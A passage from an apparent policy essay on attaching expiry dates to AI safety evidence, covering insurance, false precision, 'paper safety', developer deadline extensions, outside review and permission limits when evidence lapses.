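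Insurers could refuse to cover losses that occur after the evidence for a safety claim expires. They could easily check the date, but they have few past losses from which to price the risk, and a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. Buyers and insurers could therefore enforce expiry dates for ordinary commercial harms, but catastrophic risks need a regulator.

### False precision, paperwork and extended deadlines

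An expiry date could make weak evidence look more exact than it is. In the worked example, an error of one doubling in the measured margin would move the expiry date from eight months to four or twelve. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer between evaluations, but the company later found that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and its 2024 policy dropped the fixed number.

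This is a good reason not to treat a date as a prediction. But a developer that sets no date is assuming that the evidence is good until someone objects. Lenstra and Verheul's key lengths were useful despite their errors because readers could see every assumption and change it. A regulator could likewise publish the margin and doubling time behind each date, and use the shortest plausible period for the most serious harms. But if the plausible range ran from one month to three years, a precise date would mean little, and the regulator would do better to rely on triggers and limits on use.

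Frequent deadlines can also turn safety work into a formality. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers had already decided. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It extended the interval to six months in 2024, after finishing one round three days late. If METR's estimate is right, AI now progresses about as much on well-specified tasks in six months as it previously did in a year, so a six-month interval is much less strict than it was.

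Developers could limit the paperwork by using the inventory to identify evidence whose assumptions have changed and replacing only that evidence. Outside reviewers could check a report's quality as well as whether it is on time. For example, METR concluded that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviews also take time, and skilled reviewers are scarce, so a regulator should require them mainly for claims about severe harm.

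People who set a deadline often want to move it as it approaches. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than firm commitments. In May 2026 it moved the date for the first phase of some ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted to put the resources into another safety goal that it expected to bring greater benefits. The delay may have been sensible, and a rule against all extensions could have made safety worse. NIST's 2011 extension was easier to justify for 1024-bit RSA keys than for SHA-1.

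A developer should not be able to extend the expiry date of its own safety evidence in private. It could instead apply for an extension to a regulator or an agreed outside reviewer, publish its reasons and accept limits on the model in the meantime. Mozilla handled Worldpay's request for more SHA-1 certificates similarly. If nobody approved an extension in time, the model would lose the permissions that depended on the expired evidence. The payment agent could still read invoices and draft payments, but an employee would have to send them.
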